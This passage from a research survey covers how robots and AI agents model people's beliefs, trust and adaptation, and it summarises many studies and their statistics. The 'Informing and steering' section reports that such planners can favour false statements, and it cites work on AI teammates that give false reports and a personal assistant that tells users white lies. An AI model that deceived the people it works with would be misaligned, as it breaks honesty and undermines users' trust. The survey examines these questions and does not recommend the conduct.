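Shared jobs are often short. The repair job takes about 15 steps, which is enough for the robot to learn which device someone prefers but may not be enough to learn what they think the robot thinks. A simpler model has fewer unknowns, so it needs less evidence, and existing POMDP software can solve it. The extra beliefs in a nested model can also make its predictions worse if they are wrong.

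A simpler model can still let a person's hidden type change over time. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) models a person whose willingness to follow an AI adviser depends on how useful its advice has been. The AI's advice is always right, but each needless tip multiplies the chance that the person follows the next one by 0.7. Someone who starts out following all advice has only a 17% chance of following it after five needless tips in a row. If the AI then corrects a mistake, the chance rises to 42%. The AI can't observe this chance directly, so it estimates it from the person's decisions and uses the estimate to plan its advice.

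In a simulation of 100 decisions, this planner gave no advice when the task was familiar, and the simulated person got 91% of decisions right, compared with 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. When the simulated person also made mistakes on 20% or 30% of familiar tasks, constant advice was the best policy. Steyvers and Mayer did not test their rule for engagement on people. The rule assumes, among other things, that a person can tell whether they would have been right without the advice.

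A designer can also assume that the person's view of the AI never changes. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, model a person who can override an AI for a small penalty and who always expects that, from the next step onwards, it will do what they would do. This person overrides only if the AI's current action looks worse than their own choice by more than the penalty. In one example, a self-driving car is taking a passenger to a vegan restaurant, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop that the passenger won't be able to resist. The car can take a detour that is only two steps longer, which the passenger may not think is worth overriding. The car doesn't need to model how the passenger's expectation forms, so there are no further levels to compute. The paper's experiments also used only simulated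 people.

People revise their view of a robot as they work with it, and a rule written in advance covers only the changes its designer foresaw. Suppose a rule lowers the person's trust whenever the robot drops something. If the robot drops a component while the person's back is turned, the rule lowers their trust even though they saw nothing. The designer can add variables for whether the person was looking and whether they heard the noise, but is then rebuilding by hand part of the belief update that an I-POMDP derives from a model of what the person can observe.

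Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, built a model that lies between the two. Its hidden state includes the person's goal and abilities, and what the person believes about the robot's abilities, which is a limited form of second-order belief. The robot updates this second-order belief by assuming that the person counts the robot's successes and failures. The planner simulates the person with a fixed policy to avoid modelling a person who in turn models the robot's planning.

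### What happened with people

Three experiments from before 2025 are the early evidence that robots with such models can help real people.

Lee and colleagues had participants work with a physical robot to fill a shopping list over five rounds. Only the participant knew the list. The robot couldn't pick up small sweets, and the participant couldn't pick up a corrosive cleaning agent. Half the yellow cups were faulty, and the robot was better at choosing good ones. The robot could show what it couldn't do, for instance by hovering over the sweets, and its reward included a bonus for giving the participant an accurate idea of its abilities.

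Of the 28 participants, half worked with this robot and half with one that inferred only the shopping list. After four participants were excluded for failing a consistency check, the robot with the full model earned significantly more reward over the last three rounds (p = 0.002). Its partners also reported more trust in the robot at the end (p = 0.037), but answers to three other questions did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants revised their beliefs about what the robot could do, and these beliefs moved closer to the truth over the five rounds. But the experiment doesn't show how much the robot gained from tracking those beliefs, because the comparison robot also lacked a model of the participant's abilities and the bonus for teaching.

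You and colleagues used their repair job to test how much human error a robot should expect. To generate plausible partners, they first solved the job as if the person could also control the robot. They then varied how erratic the person's choices were, always keeping better actions more likely. One robot expected only the best actions, and two others allowed for increasing amounts of error. All three were unsure which device the person preferred.

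Ten people played a computer version of the job, with eight rounds for each robot. They finished 16% of rounds with the robot that expected only the best actions, 81% with the one that allowed for moderate error and 75% with the one that allowed for the most. People often forgot to fetch a component, and when they went back to the toolbox for it, the first robot got stuck. The robot that expected the most error had done best with simulated people, but their behavior was generated with the same amount of error that it expected. The robots' partner models took account of a cooperative robot but could not represent a person changing their mind about it. The players could also see the whole grid, which made their task easier than the one in the model.

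Natarajan and colleagues studied a robot that could interrupt or overrule people. Participants steered it across an icy grid with hidden slippery squares. Fog made these squares harder for them to spot, but the robot was equally accurate everywhere. In a first study, which analyzed data from 29 participants, the robot followed a fixed rule for when to step in. Teams scored highest when it took control and lowest when it never intervened. But the robot that took control was most participants' least favorite, and most preferred one that interrupted them and explained why.

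A robot that considers only the score would therefore keep taking control, and people might stop using it. For the second study, Natarajan and colleagues built a robot that estimated each person's willingness to comply and planned its interventions around that estimate. They recruited 28 people and analysed data from 25. Each person played two rounds with each of three robots: the adaptive one, one that followed the fixed rule and one designed to hinder them. The adaptive robot had the best team scores, and 17 of the 25 participants ranked it first. This doesn't prove the estimate of compliance was responsible, because the adaptive robot also searched many steps ahead, while the fixed rule looked only a short way. A version with the same kind of search and no human model scored lower, but Natarajan and colleagues ran it only with simulated users.

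Since 2025, researchers have worked with much more complex hidden goals. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, where the player can see a blueprint and the assistant can't. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so the assistant can't keep a list of them as the robot in the 30-recipe kitchen did. Instead, a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next, and a tree search uses both predictions. If the assistant builds the walls too high and the player breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant removes the others.

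Sixteen people each built the same house five times: once for practice and then, in varying order, alone and with three different assistants.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate a human helper | 1.7 |
| Assistance game | 3.1 |
| Expert human player | 4.0 |

People also needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a fixed model of how people build, based on recordings of five players. The model could react to what had happened in the game but contained no explicit beliefs about the assistant.

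People can also change their goal partway through a job. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a robot that tracks a person's intentions as they change. Participants found it less tiring to work with than a robot that moved only under their control. But they felt safer with the robot they controlled, and one said this was because it didn't move on its own.

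### Tracking beliefs about a household

A robot may also need to know what a person believes about the world. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, simulated a person who comes home to find most household objects moved. A robot follows the person from room to room and keeps two maps, one of where things are and one of where the person thinks they are. Whenever the robot sees the person, it works out what they could have seen on the way and updates the second map.

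The robot estimated where the person thought each object was, with an average error of about 0.36 metres. Much of this error came from the simulator, since it was up to 0.25 metres even when nothing had moved. The robot then used a language model to decide which misplaced objects to mention before an activity such as cooking. With the most cautious prompt, 77% of the objects it chose were relevant, but it chose only 41% of those it should have mentioned.

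These results come from simulation. Kolb and colleagues also demonstrated the system on a physical robot, but without a participant study. The simulated person noticed every visible object and updated their memory the same way the robot did. A real person might walk past the kettle without noticing that it had moved. The system also doesn't represent what the person thinks about the robot, so it supplies only one part of an I-POMDP.

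### The test that nesting has to pass

To show that nested beliefs are worth the added complexity, an experiment would have to compare a robot that uses a nested model with one that uses a hidden-type model on the same task. Both robots would need the same sensors, possible actions, list of goals and skills, starting probabilities, training data and planning time. The hidden-type robot should also have a trust variable that can change, since designers already know how to add one. The only difference would be that the nested robot works out what the person believes about it from what the person has seen. Those beliefs would have to change during the task and affect what the person does, or both robots would make the same predictions.

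None of the experiments with people described above made this comparison. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) reports a pilot with five participants that isolated one part of a partner model. The pilot compared a robot that estimated the person's private target with one that had the same planning and conversation abilities but kept no such estimate. This tests whether it helps to infer a person's goal, but not whether it helps to model the person as thinking about the robot.

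The closest match is a theoretical paper, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), which compares two robots that have the same list of goals and the same starting belief. Each robot helps a person finish one of two four-block shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, and then the robot places the last one.

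The "literal" robot assumes that the person ignores it. Someone who wants the wide shape must then place a block at the side, and someone who wants the tall shape does so half the time. If *b* is the robot's initial probability for the wide shape, a block at the side raises it to

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

With *b* = 0.2, the result is only one third, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If *b* is below one third, someone who wants the wide shape can't get it built, whatever move they make.

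The nested robot models the person as anticipating how a literal robot would react. Someone who wants the tall shape would then put their block on top, because that leaves no doubt, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape and completes it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result if each goal has its own signal and sending it carries no penalty.

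The proof assumes that people really do choose their moves this way. With b = 0.2, and if that figure is accurate, the pair would build the right shape this often:

| Robot | Person who signals | Person who ignores the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 80% | 80% |
| Nested | 100% | 60% |

The nested robot does worse with a person who ignores it because it takes every block at the side as a signal, and half the people who want the tall shape put their block there without meaning anything by it. With these numbers, the nested robot is the better choice only if more than half of people signal. A robot that kept both models could learn which one fits the person over several shapes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac had no human participants, so their work doesn't show how many people would signal.

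## Modelling what the person thinks the agent knows

In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building task, a person must predict how the robot will interpret each block to signal a goal. People can get that prediction wrong because neither they nor the robot can directly observe the other's internal state. To allow for such mistakes, a robot needs second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what the person believes about the robot.

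A person's beliefs about how much the robot has understood matter a great deal in teaching, because the person uses them to decide what to show next and when to stop. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) studied this problem with a sorting game in *What Do You Think I Think?*. Every card has a colour, a fill, a number and a shape, each with three possible values. The teacher knows a secret rule, such as "red cards go in bin 1, blue cards go in bin 2, and green cards can go in either", and sorts cards one at a time while a software learner has to work out the rule. There are 24 possible rules, since there are four features to sort by, three choices of value for bin 1 and two for bin 2.

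Each card in bin 1 rules out every rule that would have sent it to bin 2. The table compares two ways of teaching the red-and-blue rule. In both, the cards in bin 1 all differ from one another in fill, number and shape.

| Card | Thorough teacher | Rules left | Teacher who sticks to red and blue | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red in bin 1 | 16 | red in bin 1 | 16 |
| 2 | green in bin 1 | 8 | red in bin 1 | 10 |
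| 3 | green in bin 1 | 2 | red in bin 1 | 4 |
| 4 | green in bin 2 | 1 | blue in bin 2 | 3 |

However many red and blue cards the second teacher sorts, the learner will never be able to narrow the possible rules to fewer than three. It has not seen a green card, so the rule could still be that green belongs in bin 2 and blue can go anywhere, or that green belongs in bin 1 and red can go anywhere. The rule seems obvious to the teacher, who sees a red pile and a blue pile and ends the lesson. If the learner then has to guess, it will be right one time in three.

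Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, attribute this kind of failure to teachers who overestimate what the robot can do. Teachers who underestimate it repeat demonstrations that add nothing. In one experiment, 30 novices guided a robot arm by hand through a small maze to teach it to cross from any point in a starting area. With some forms of guidance, a screen showed the paths the robot could now manage in green and the ones it would get wrong in red. Across this experiment and a second one with 36 people, feedback and guidance raised the share of the task learned per demonstration by about 169% to 180% over unguided teaching.

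That display did not model the teacher. It showed everyone everything the robot knew, which works when that knowledge fits in one picture. A robot learning to run a kitchen would have to choose what to report, and the most useful choice depends on what the teacher has wrongly assumed.

A robot can also reveal what it knows during a lesson. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Each time the teacher picked an object, the learner moved towards the bin where it expected the object to go. This feedback led to better learning when the learner had started with a strong wrong assumption. A learner that had started with no preference learned no better with feedback, but its teachers judged its progress more accurately. A third learner could not take shape into account, so it could not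 learn one of the rules. With feedback, its teachers kept trying for longer and ended up with a more accurate idea of what it could do.

Huang and colleagues then replaced the moving character with a physical robot that turned its head towards the expected bin. Nine of the 17 participants realised what the head movement meant, and only those nine taught better with it. The others thought the robot was nodding or looking at where the object had come from. Everyone taught without feedback first, so practice may explain part of the gain in both experiments.

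### A teacher inside the learner's state

Woodward and Wood (2012), in *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP*, proposed that the hidden state a robot estimates should include its human teacher and whatever the robot is supposed to learn, such as the angle at which to hold a screwdriver. Everything the teacher does, from a demonstration to a frown, counts as an observation. The robot uses these observations to estimate what the teacher wants, what the teacher thinks the robot knows, and further levels of nested beliefs. It then chooses its next action by expected reward, which could increase as the robot becomes more certain about the task.

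Woodward and Wood expected such a robot to interrupt, ask for clarification and correct misunderstandings without anyone programming it to. In the card game, if the teacher kept sorting red cards after the learner had understood them, the learner would interrupt to say that it was clear about red but unsure about green. If the teacher put a card in an unexpected bin, the learner might ask for clarification in case it was a mistake. If the learner asked about green cards and the teacher answered about blue ones, the learner would correct the misunderstanding. The interruption and the correction require a second-order belief because in both cases the teacher has a false belief about the learner, whereas the clarification requires only a belief about what the teacher meant.

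The same calculation should often lead the robot to stay quiet, because interrupting can cut off a useful demonstration. It should also lead the robot to glance at the teacher occasionally, so the teacher doesn't have to stop to check whether the robot is paying attention.

These were predictions, and Woodward and Wood reported no experimental results. They thought sampling could keep the belief update manageable, but knew of no effective way to handle the branching of future actions and observations. They also left open how many levels the robot should use and which model to use at the lowest level.

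### Building biases into the partner model

Callaghan and colleagues implemented part of this idea in a learner. The learner holds a level-2 belief (in the original numbering) about which rule is correct and which of several models fits the teacher. Each teacher model includes a belief about what the learner currently believes. The learner revises all of these every turn with the I-POMDP update.

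The teacher models differ in how strongly two well-known biases affect them. The first is the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles what one has in mind. A red card in bin 1 looks just like the rule "red in bin 1", so the teacher feels it must be very instructive, although a green card may rule out more alternatives. The second is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for what fits one's expectations. Someone teaching the red-and-blue rule expects the learner's replies to be about red and blue, not diamonds.

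Callaghan and colleagues represent both biases by changing the observation function inside the teacher model. In a biased model, the probability of an observation under a rule also depends on how many features the observation shares with the rule, and a parameter sets the strength of this effect. Both biases use the same formula, but the representativeness heuristic distorts what the teacher thinks the learner infers from the cards, while confirmation bias distorts what the teacher infers from the learner's replies.

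Each teacher model predicts which card the teacher will place next, and the learner assigns more probability to the models that predict correctly. The learner can infer little from a single red card, because biased and unbiased teachers might both start with one. A long run of red and blue cards suggests that the teacher is biased.

The learner then looks for a gap between what it knows and what the teacher thinks it knows. Let *p* be the probability that the learner gives to some feature of the rule, such as "the cards are sorted by colour". Let qₘ be the probability that a teacher of type *m* thinks the learner gives to it. The score for speaking up about that feature is

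score = p · Σ P(m) · qₘ · |p − qₘ|, summed over the teacher models

In the table above, ten rules remain possible after the second teacher's two red cards, and four of them are about colour, so p = 0.4. Suppose the learner is 80% sure that this teacher is biased and thinks the learner is already certain the rule is about colour, so qₘ = 1. The learner assigns the other 20% to an unbiased teacher, who knows the true figure is 0.4 and so adds nothing to the score. The score is 0.4 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.19. If the score exceeds a threshold, which Callaghan and colleagues set by trial, the learner addresses the misunderstanding.

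If the teacher thinks the learner is certain, the score is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when the learner's probability p is 50%. The learner therefore speaks up most readily about features it is unsure of. A feature that the learner has almost ruled out scores low, even though the gap between the learner and the teacher is widest there.

*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) applies the same kind of comparison to a robot that explains itself. The paper describes two networks with the same structure, one for the robot's own beliefs, desires and intentions and one for its estimate of how the user sees them. Because the networks match part for part, the robot can find what the user has not yet understood and talk about that. In this simplified version, the robot's own beliefs stay fixed.

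### What the learner tells the teacher

By default, the card-sorting learner makes one confidence statement about a feature that it would gain a lot from settling. The statement begins with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if", depending on how evenly the learner's belief is spread. When the learner detects a gap, it adds what Callaghan and colleagues call an understanding statement. In a typical combined message, the learner tells the teacher that they seem to want it to know the cards are sorted by shape, but that fill is still possible.

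The learner chooses what to say from its scores at the current step. It does not work out which cards the teacher would place in response, what it would say after those, or how much sooner the lesson would end. An agent that solved the I-POMDP would do all of this, but Callaghan and colleagues left this planning out because it takes more computation than any other part. Their experiment therefore tests nested belief tracking with a hand-built feedback rule, but not I-POMDP planning.

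In the first tests, the learner worked with simulated teachers whose biases were known. It ended up giving 90% probability to the correct teacher model when the teacher was unbiased and 99% when the teacher was biased. Lessons with the biased teacher were much longer. The learner also raised one false alarm, when it reported that the unbiased teacher seemed to want squiggles in bin 1. The teacher's rule put diamonds in bin 1 and ovals in bin 2. Squiggles could go in either bin, and a card that helps to show this can look like a lesson about squiggles.

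### An experiment with thirty teachers

Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people and analysed data from 30, excluding three who had not understood the task and two for whom the software had failed. Each person taught three learners on a computer, in varying order, and could earn an extra dollar by ending the lesson at the moment the learner knew the rule.

A learner without a teacher model can't make understanding statements, so it would normally tell the teacher less. To make the comparison fairer, Callaghan and colleagues let both baseline learners make two confidence statements at some steps.

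| Learner | When it makes two statements | What the two statements are |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | when it detects a gap | an understanding statement and a confidence statement |
| Matched | whenever the second-order model would have | two confidence statements |
| Random | at random steps | two confidence statements |

The second-order and matched learners use the same method to time their messages, but the content of those messages differs. The matched and random learners send the same kind of message at different times. The matched learner still relies on nested beliefs, because its timing comes from a second-order model.

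The main measure was the information the teacher's next card gave the learner, as a fraction of what the best available card would have given. In the example above, a second red card scores about 0.68, because it leaves 10 of the 16 rules when a green one could have left 8.

After a single statement, people placed more informative cards for the second-order learner than for the random one (p < 0.0006). They also placed more informative cards for the matched learner than for the random one (p < 0.025), and the matched and second-order learners did not differ significantly. All three learners make the same kind of single statement, so the improvement comes from when the statement is made.

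After two statements, people placed more informative cards for the second-order learner than for the matched learner (p < 0.0025) or the random learner (p < 0.003). The random learner sometimes made two statements very early, when almost any card is informative, so Callaghan and colleagues counted its results only from the third step. The comparison with the matched learner needed no such adjustment and is the better evidence that the content of the statements helps.

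It is less clear which part of the content helps. An understanding statement names what the teacher seems to be teaching and an alternative that the learner has not ruled out. A learner with no model of the teacher could name the two most likely rules, but none of the three learners did that.

People rated the second-order learner's feedback as more useful, at 3.62 on average against 3.14 for each of the others. The effects on the length of the lesson were weaker:

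- The number of cards before a successful finish did not differ significantly across the three learners (p < 0.082), although a direct comparison between the second-order and matched learners did favour the former (p < 0.044).
- Premature attempts to end the lesson fell only marginally (p < 0.100 overall, and p < 0.065 against the matched learner).
- The total time, the time spent choosing each card and the number of unneeded cards at the end showed no significant difference.

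The second of these results matters most for the problem of stopping too early, and it is among the weakest. People felt no more confident about what the second-order learner knew, and many said the three learners felt much the same to teach. Callaghan and colleagues attribute this partly to the game being simple, since most people found a good enough strategy whichever learner they had. The study didn't separately check whether participants had the biases that the learner attributed to them.

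### What the person thinks the agent is trying to do

People also form beliefs about where an agent is heading. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person and an AI that need both a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out a fire. If the AI expects the person to take the nearer hydrant whatever it does, it will take a longer route to get the extinguisher. But if the person watches the AI and adjusts, the AI can head for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to them.

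In their main experiment, a person and an AI moved around an eight-by-eight grid without talking. Each could reach two goals, a star and a triangle, and they scored only if they ended up at the same shape. Yu and colleagues trained one AI with a simulated partner that imitated recorded human moves. They trained another, Belief-AI, with a simulated partner that also inferred the AI's goal from its movements, on the assumption that the AI moved like a typical person. These were the team scores in simulation:

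| Simulated person | AI trained on human behaviour alone | Belief-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does not infer the AI's goal | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Infers the AI's goal | 0.66 | 0.77 |

As with Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robots, the deeper model helps when the partner attends to the agent and does harm when the partner doesn't. Yu and colleagues then had 400 people each play 30 games with one of five AIs. Belief-AI did significantly better than all the others, including the AI trained on human behaviour alone (p < 0.0001). In one layout it moved up at the start, towards its star, and 10 of 12 people went to the star too. In the same layout, an AI trained only with copies of itself moved down without making its goal clear, and 5 of 13 people ended up at the same shape.

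This comparison is closer to a fair test of nesting than the card game, since the two AIs had the same training method and the same human data. But Belief-AI learned a fixed policy by practising with a partner that could read its movements. This practice rewarded clear movements, so Belief-AI did not have to track what each person believed during the game.

Clear movements may explain much of the gain, because people were poor at reading unclear ones. People picked the right goal out of two only 55% to 60% of the time when Yu and colleagues showed them the paths of AIs that did not try to make their goals clear. They did much better with an AI that had been given a bonus in training for making its goal easy to infer. In a simpler grid, the belief model matched only 58% of people's guesses, compared with 50% for a model that assumed shortest paths, so it was useful on average but a poor guide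 to what any one person believed.

### Reading a person's view of the robot from their actions

The belief trackers described so far depend heavily on simulating what the person saw and what they would have concluded, which requires a good guess at what the person believed beforehand. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) tried instead to infer people's beliefs from their actions. For example, someone who trusts a robot arm to stay within its work area will walk closer to it than someone who doesn't.

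Brooks and Szafir recruited 102 people to steer a character past a virtual robot that stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed goal or chased the character. They told participants which behaviour to expect and checked that they had understood. They used a simplified I-POMDP in which the person saw everything and never changed their mind about the robot. They set its reward parameters with data from 10 participants and tested it on the other 92.

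The program identified the person's view of the robot from their movements alone 45.2% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Most of its errors were mix-ups between the two robots that were safe to pass closely, or between the two that weren't. So it could often identify whether people thought the robot was dangerous, even when it couldn't identify why. This information did not significantly improve its predictions of where they were going. Callaghan and colleagues' learner combines the two approaches by simulating the teacher's beliefs and then checking the teacher models against the cards the teacher places.

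People also differ in how they teach, which affects what a robot should conclude from each example. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a robot that sorts screws into long and short. A person helps by pointing at a short one. Some people point at the longest screw that still counts as short, which nearly reveals the dividing line, and others point at any short screw. In simulation, a robot that estimated both the dividing line and the person's habit made fewer errors than one that assumed everybody had the same habit. It still did better over time when it started with a wrong estimate of how common each habit was. Losey and O'Malley apply the same reasoning to a robot that teaches a person without knowing how that person interprets its actions. They tested both cases without human participants.

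### Informing and steering

A robot that can estimate what a person believes can also work out what to say to change that belief. The I-POMDP's value equation has no term that rewards true beliefs, so a false statement gets a higher value than a true one if it would lead the partner to do something that earns more reward.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, argue that deception can occur in a cooperative team without malice or any mistake about the goal. In their example, two teammates search a building after an earthquake and can exchange only short messages. One falsely reports that an area is clear, to send the other to a different part of the building without having to negotiate. Later, one of them has to explain a roundabout route. Rubble blocks several passages, but it is quicker to say, falsely, that a single door is blocked.

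The personal assistant in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) tells its user white lies to get them to eat healthily. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) warns that people may not realise that what looks like a simple tool is modelling them.

One reply, from Alon and colleagues, is that an agent with the same goal as its partner has no incentive to hide or falsify information. This holds in the card game, where a teacher teaches better with a more accurate picture of the learner, but not in the collapsed building, where the teammates share a goal and the false message still helps because the true one would take longer to send.

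A designer can rule out such messages directly. Chakraborti and Kambhampati note that their method for generating explanations normally adds information to a person's model of the task only if it agrees with the robot's model, and that without this restriction the method can produce lies. The card-sorting learner has a similar safeguard because it builds its confidence statements from its own belief about the rule.

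Chakraborti and Kambhampati also asked 147 people what they thought of the behaviour in the building. People were divided over the false report about the cleared area, whether the teammates were two people or a person and a robot. They were more willing to accept the white lie about the door, especially when a person told it to a robot. Most of that support disappeared once they heard that the teammate would find out, except where the teammate was a robot.

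## When agent and person adapt to each other

When an agent changes what a person believes, it usually changes what that person does next, and the agent then has to respond. Mutual adaptation, in which each party adjusts its behaviour to the other during the same job, can go wrong even when both are willing to adapt.

Suppose the robot starts a stew while the cook starts a salad. Each sees the mismatch and switches to the other's dish, so now the robot is making salad and the cook is making stew. If both always copy what the other did last, they never match. If each switches with probability *p* after a mismatch, they match on the next attempt only when exactly one of them switches:

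P(match) = 2p(1 − p)

If the robot and the cook each switch with probability p, the chance that exactly one of them switches is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 50%. At p = 0.9 it is only 18%, the same as for a stubborn pair with p = 0.1, and the pair needs between five and six attempts on average. If one always switches and the other never does, they need one attempt. The robot's best level of flexibility therefore depends on the cook's, which the robot can't see. In *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) saw the same failure in a cooking game. Agents trained by standard methods kept switching between recipes when their partners also adapted.

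Stew and salad are conventions here, meaning incompatible ways of succeeding at the same task. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) compare conventions to languages. Two strangers who each speak several languages, some better than others, may try a few before settling on one. Formally, two strategies belong to the same convention if they earn almost as much together as the weaker of them earns with a copy of itself, and to different conventions if they earn much less. If two stew-makers earn 10, two salad-makers earn 8 and a mixed pair earns 0, stew and salad are different conventions, and stew is the better one.

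### Estimating how readily a person adapts

Early models included the person's flexibility in the hidden state. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, 2017) describes a person and a robot who have to turn a table before carrying it through a door. The robot prefers the direction that leaves it facing the door, so that it can see the exit. If the two push in different directions, the table doesn't move.

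In the model, which Nikolaidis and others first published in 2016, the person switches to the robot's strategy with probability α, called their adaptability. The robot estimates α from what happens when they disagree. Suppose it starts at even odds between α = 0 and α = 0.75. If the person keeps pushing their own way after the robot has shown its preference, the probability of the adaptable type falls to

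0.5 × 0.25 / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1) = 20%

After a second refusal it is 6%, so the robot may as well follow the person's choice. In simulated runs, the robot complied with a person whose adaptability was zero and guided more adaptable people to the better direction.

In several experiments with people, Nikolaidis found that teams did significantly better when the person and the robot both adapted than when only the robot did. But adaptability wasn't a stable trait. When participants later passed the robot in a hallway, 79% of those who had insisted on their own way with the table did so again, while only half of those who had given way with the table gave way again.

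In this hidden-type model, the person switches or doesn't, and the robot never considers why. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) presents a second model that includes the person's reason for changing. In the study, people cleared a table with a robot whose limits they didn't know. The robot might knock a bin off the table when reaching for one bottle, and it couldn't lift another because the bottle was full of water. A person who sees the bin fall will move the bins next time, adapting to the robot without copying it, but will still have no reason to empty the bottle.

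In this model, the person always chooses the best reply to the robot's action given what they think the robot can do. Each time the robot acts, they learn the true rewards for that action with some probability. The robot can therefore gain by failing early. Suppose clearing the near bottle earns 4 a round, and the far bottle earns 0 until the person knows to empty it and 10 afterwards. One failed lift teaches them this with probability 0.8. If the robot can tell whether they have learned, then with two rounds left a failed lift is worth

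0 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8

Clearing the near bottle twice is worth 8. With only one round left, the robot should take the 4.

If the robot can see whether the person has learned, the time needed to find the best plan grows only polynomially with the number of actions and rounds. If it can't, each action may be unseen, seen but perhaps not understood, or understood, so ten actions give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible states. In an experiment with people, this model led to significantly better team performance than policies that assumed the person would adapt completely. The model includes a changing human belief about the robot, but the belief changes at random, with a given probability. The robot doesn't work out what the person would infer from what they saw.

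Jiang and Odom (2018), in *Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams*, used the I-POMDP itself to decide who should lead. Their robot searches a disaster site for victims under a remote operator's control, and at each moment either follows the operator's command or takes over. They argued that because the robot receives the operator's commands directly, it can use them in place of a model of the operator's beliefs. The resulting model has 40 interactive states, which combine the operator's latest behaviour (searching locally or moving on), ten levels of how thoroughly the robot has searched the area, and whether it has found a victim. An ordinary POMDP solver can handle this model, which represents very little of the operator's thinking.

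Jiang and Odom simulated three operators in a search for ten victims, with thirty runs. The novice moved at random, the expert knew where the victims were, and the intermediate operator behaved like each of them half the time. Letting the robot take over significantly improved the search with the novice (p = 0.0025) and the intermediate operator (p = 0.027), and made no significant difference with the expert. None of the operators reacted to being overruled, so the experiment tests whether the robot can recognise poor searching but doesn't test mutual adaptation.

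### Why no learner can adapt to everyone

A robot could learn what works with this cook without a partner model. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that no learning rule can do this reliably with every possible adaptive partner.

Suppose a robot and a cook each choose one of *N* dishes every day, forever, and receive a reward of 1 if they match. The robot's goal is for its long-run average reward to equal that of the best single dish it could have stuck to from the start. An unforgiving cook can prevent this by refusing to cooperate after one wrong choice. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider only forgiving cooks, meaning that if the robot sticks to a dish for long enough, its average reward settles at the same value for that dish, whatever happened before.

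The robot still can't win, because it doesn't know how long "long enough" is. There are two ways to fail:

- **The robot eventually settles on a dish.** The cook chooses at random until the robot has almost certainly settled. From then on the cook will match one particular dish, the one the robot was least likely to pick. The robot sees only random choices and has no reason to move.
- **The robot never stops experimenting.** The cook chooses at random for slightly longer than the robot usually sticks to any dish, and would then have matched it. The robot almost always leaves too soon.

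A robot that tosses a coin between the two approaches does badly with at least one of these cooks. For large enough *N*, the robot's average shortfall can be made at least as large as any figure below

½ × ((N − 2) / N)²

With ten dishes this is 0.32, out of a maximum reward of 1.

These cooks are designed with full knowledge of the robot's learning rule, so the theorem doesn't show that robots will fail with ordinary people. The theorem also relies on some cooks whose behaviour no computer program could reproduce. It is still unknown whether a computable learner could succeed with every computable forgiving partner. But a milder version of the problem arises with a cook who follows a natural rule, counting the robot's past choices and preparing for the most common one. After 100 days of stew, the robot would have to make salad for 101 days before this cook changed. A robot that tried salad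 for a month would wrongly conclude that the cook won't make salad.

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt for a reason. One version uses ordered levels like those of an I-POMDP, starting from partners who follow fixed strategies. This might rule out the cook who waits slightly longer than the robot does, because that behaviour may not be a best response to any plausible robot. Loftin and Oliehoek left it to future work to prove that a learner can succeed under this assumption. Ordering also breaks the symmetry that keeps two copycats from matching each other's actions, since they no longer follow the same rule.

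### NestRL, one level at a time

Biswas and colleagues' training method, NestRL, builds such an ordering into practice games. Two players make a salad in a version of Overcooked, separated by a divider they can't cross. All three recipes (lettuce and onion, tomato and carrot, potato and broccoli) need one ingredient from each side. Each player has to chop an ingredient and put it on a shared plate, and the player on the right delivers the dish. The players can't talk. They play five games in a row with the same partner, with at most 40 steps per game.

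Each recipe has one level-0 script. Each level-1 player practises with all three scripts and has to work out which one it is playing with. Biswas and colleagues trained ten level-1 players as practice partners and held out ten others for testing. They then froze the practice partners, which could still react during a game but no longer learned from one game to the next. They trained the level-2 agent with partners drawn at random from this frozen group.

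Both learned levels use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network to make rewarded choices more likely. Delivering a salad earns 10 points, and useful steps towards that earn small rewards.

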